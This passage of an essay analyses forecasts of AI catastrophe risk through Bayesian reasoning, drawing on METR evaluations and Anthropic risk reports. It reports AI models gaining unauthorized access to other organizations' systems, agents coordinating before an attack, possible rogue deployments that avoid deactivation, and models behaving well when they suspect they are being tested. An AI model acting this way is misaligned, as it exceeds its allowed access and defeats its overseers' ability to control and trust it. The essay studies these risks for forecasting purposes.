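with logarithms to base 10. The value of the question is the average of this quantity over the two answers, weighted by their chances. Logarithms give small credences more weight than squaring the changes would. If we squared them, a move from 15% to 18% would count 900 times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%. With this formula it counts about nine times as much.

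The woman's question has a value of 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.217, so her question is about 2% as informative as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is 25% likely, an example would be a question about an event that has a 20% chance of happening. Her credence would fall to about 6% if the event happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't.

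### Why one of the best questions closed so little of the gap

The question that most narrowed the gap between the two sides was about METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could effectively plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant and examined the pair in the middle, whom they call Blake and Yael.

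| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present credence in catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Credence if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Credence if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. They will disagree less only if it doesn't. The researchers combined the two people's estimates into a 22% chance of a finding. Weighting the two gaps by 22% and 78% gives about 21.7 points, which is one point less than the present gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of about 1.2 points.)

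Nearly all of this narrowing depends on Blake's estimate. Yael expects no change in her own credence on average, and by her figures the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Blake thinks METR is less likely to find the abilities, so he expects Yael's credence to fall to about 21.1%. He can reasonably expect her to move towards him, but she can't expect this, as with the brother and sister who disagreed about a coming test.

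### What each group was waiting for

The next table gives the figures for this question and four others. Each figure is a separate group median, so the numbers in a row don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
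| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from a 2022 tournament gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war lasting at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

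The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would change its view most if alignment researchers changed theirs, and the sceptics would if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that people they trust had learned something important. It is sensible to use experts this way, but if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to become worried, none of them will respond to the evidence first.

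Some popular topics hardly mattered to the forecasts. The median member of each group would not change their forecast at all if they learned that US economic growth had averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, or that the US government required tests before companies released AI systems.

Under Carlsmith's limit on growth, a sceptic with a credence of 0.1% could assign at most a 10% chance to that credence ever reaching 1%. The sceptics mostly said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. For example, their median credence would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events.

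### Which of these events have come close

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which bears on the first question, covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that study, the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without their developers' permission, but could not have made them very robust. A robust deployment is hard to shut down, so the agents fell short of the third ability in that question.

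With four years left, the sceptics' median probability of 1% for a positive answer now looks too low. Suppose a sceptic raises hers to 20% and still thinks she would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% after a positive answer and 0.1% after a negative one. Even before the question is resolved, her credence in catastrophe should be 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.28%, nearly three times her old figure.

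There have also been real break-ins. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

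Anthropic says that its models in these incidents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A sceptic may conclude that the models were doing what they took to be an exercise. Someone more worried may reply that a capable system that misunderstands its surroundings is dangerous too. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this kind of disagreement, suggesting that people who expect AI to be dangerous imagine an alarming event when they consider a positive answer, while sceptics imagine one that only technically meets the conditions.

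AI progress has gone furthest on the mathematics question. Most participants had thought it unlikely that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Both groups' own figures imply that they should not change their minds much about catastrophe, and that the concerned group should become slightly less worried.

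### Forecasts of progress

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In one of the first rounds, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous mathematical problems, which include Navier–Stokes, each carry a $1 million prize.

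The solution arrived about a year later, in 2026. That is consistent with the forecast for 2040, but the timing is still informative. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, or over 10% a year, while the least optimistic quarter gave at most 30%, or just over 2% a year. On this rough measure, such an early solution was more than four times as likely on the optimistic view as on the pessimistic one.

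Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

AI researchers have also revised their forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2022, their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060. In its 2023 survey, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the researchers had a good reason to reconsider.

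A 13-year change in the 50% date may correspond to a modest change in credence. If the combined forecast in 2022 gave a 40% chance by 2047, the later survey raised that chance by only ten points. Someone who is very unsure when a technology will arrive spreads her credence over many decades, so a small change in credence can move the 50% date a long way.

Faster progress does not automatically mean greater risk. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

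The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant gave chances of 30% and 40% respectively to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole period, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later.

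This should make some sceptics more sensitive to fast progress than their answers suggest. If someone thinks AI is dangerous in the long run but considers this century safe mainly because progress will be slow, each sign of faster progress should shift some of the risk they expect later into this century. Faster progress in mathematics gives less reason for a change of mind to someone who relies instead on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

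### Changes that come from the question or the panel

Two surveys can give different results because their questions are worded differently, even if nobody has changed their mind. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked both when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. This 69-year effect of wording was more than five times as large as the change in the task forecast between 2022 and 2023.

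Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million among people who were asked for odds of "1 in X" and shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study sometimes gave very different answers within a few weeks. When they had ten minutes to consider the two deadly AI events, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if those events happened. The median was 17% when concerned participants had about an hour and a more precise question. Some may have changed their minds after thinking harder, but the new wording could also account for part of the drop.

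Comparing different groups of people can be just as misleading. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The sceptics in the 2023 study began at 0.10%, even though their question also covered the collapse of civilization. The institute had picked them for their scepticism, so the lower figure doesn't show that superforecasters had become less worried.

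The longitudinal panel avoids some of these problems by going back to the same people, but one of its questions led to a dispute. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that point as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow. The institute first reported these figures as the experts' probabilities for each scenario.

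Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert might answer 23% because she thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid, or because she is sure that 23% of the panel will. One of the researchers defended the approach as a way to reward good forecasts on a question with no objective answer. But by December 2025, the institute had changed its report to describe the figures as predicted shares.

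The distinction will matter if the panel answers this question again. If the average for rapid progress rises from 23% to 40%, the experts may now expect faster progress, or they may only expect more people to call the same progress rapid. People already disagree about the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Some respondents thought the world had already reached that scenario in 2025, while a critic thought it was close to human-level AI.

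### What a run in one direction can show

Several of these forecasts turned out to be too cautious about AI progress, but that doesn't show the forecasters were irrational, because their errors are not independent. Suppose 300 experts all bring their forecasts forward after trying the same new model. If each had thought the model was as likely to disappoint as to impress them, there was about a 50% chance that nearly all of them would move in this direction. Their revisions shouldn't be counted as 300 separate mistakes, for the same reason that 300 people losing money on one coin toss shouldn't be counted as 300 separate losing tosses.

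Reflection applies to credences in a fixed claim, such as "AI will do every task better than people by 2040", but not to the year in which a credence passes 50%. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance each year that this kind of AI will arrive. Her 50% date is always about 13.5 years away, so each year without it moves the date a year later. She is 95% sure that the date will move next year, and she has nothing to correct. Her credence that the AI will arrive by 2040 will probably fall slightly, but there is a 5% chance that it will jump to 1, so the credence she expects to have next year equals the one she has now.

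If a forecaster says that AI always beats her predictions and will probably beat the next one too, she doesn't believe the prediction she is about to make. She should move the predicted date earlier until she thinks it is as likely to be too early as too late. The mathematical results give forecasters some reason to do this for similar questions, but a few related successes are weak evidence about unrelated questions, such as how soon robots will do housework.

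It is harder to tell whether the researchers could have foreseen their own revision in 2023. If they hadn't expected a system like ChatGPT so soon, the revision was a normal response to news. If they had expected it and changed their forecasts only because they had used it, they made the mistake Carlsmith describes. Both explanations fit the two combined forecasts. Each researcher's 2022 predictions about the following year would help to tell which is right.

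### Low risk because of limited abilities

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned Anthropic models would act in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a model tampering with an organization's systems or decisions "very low" in February 2026, then raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent security incidents.

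The ratings cover different models, so the increase is not simply a change of mind. The first covered models in use by the summer of 2025, while the August rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model that Anthropic had not released. Someone could have predicted in 2025, without violating Reflection, that the rating would rise, just as the parent of a 12-year-old can expect to worry more about the child's driving at 17.

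But the incidents also gave Anthropic new information about older models. One of the four break-ins took place in January 2026, shortly before the "very low" rating, and Anthropic did not find it until August. A rating may therefore be too low because an incident has already happened but has not yet been discovered.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

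The reason matters a great deal to someone who expects AI to become more capable. Good alignment training might also make later models safe, whereas a lack of ability protects people only while it lasts. Suppose a woman puts the risk of catastrophe from this year's models at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's models will be capable enough for the main source of reassurance to disappear, in which case she would put the risk from them at 1%. Otherwise she would stay at 0.1%. Her credence that next year's models will cause a catastrophe should now be

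0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 0.1% = 0.73%

She can keep the 0.1% for this year's models, because that is a different claim. But she would be mistaken to read that the risk was low and apply the 0.1% to next year's models too. Her estimate of the risk over the century should already include the increase she expects.

A year without a catastrophe should not reassure her much either. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that current training methods produce models with dangerous aims. If such models are still too weak to do serious harm, a harmless year is just as likely with dangerous aims as without them, and her estimate should stay at 20%. If they were strong enough that dangerous aims would lead to obvious harm half the time, a harmless year would lower it to 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. Good behaviour is better evidence about a model's aims when the model is able to do damage. Reassuring results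 are also weaker evidence if models suspect they are being tested, since a dangerous model might then behave well.

METR's other work gives her reason to expect that the argument from limited abilities will become harder to use. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

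Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which SiliconANGLE describes as twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, but it was less confident than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

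A later review might no longer be able to rule out dangerous abilities. This could happen because the models have become dangerous or because the reviewers have run out of hard enough tasks. As with a passed safety test, the woman has to compare how often reviewers would reach this conclusion about dangerous models and about safe ones. If they would also reach it about most safe models, she should be only a little more worried than before.
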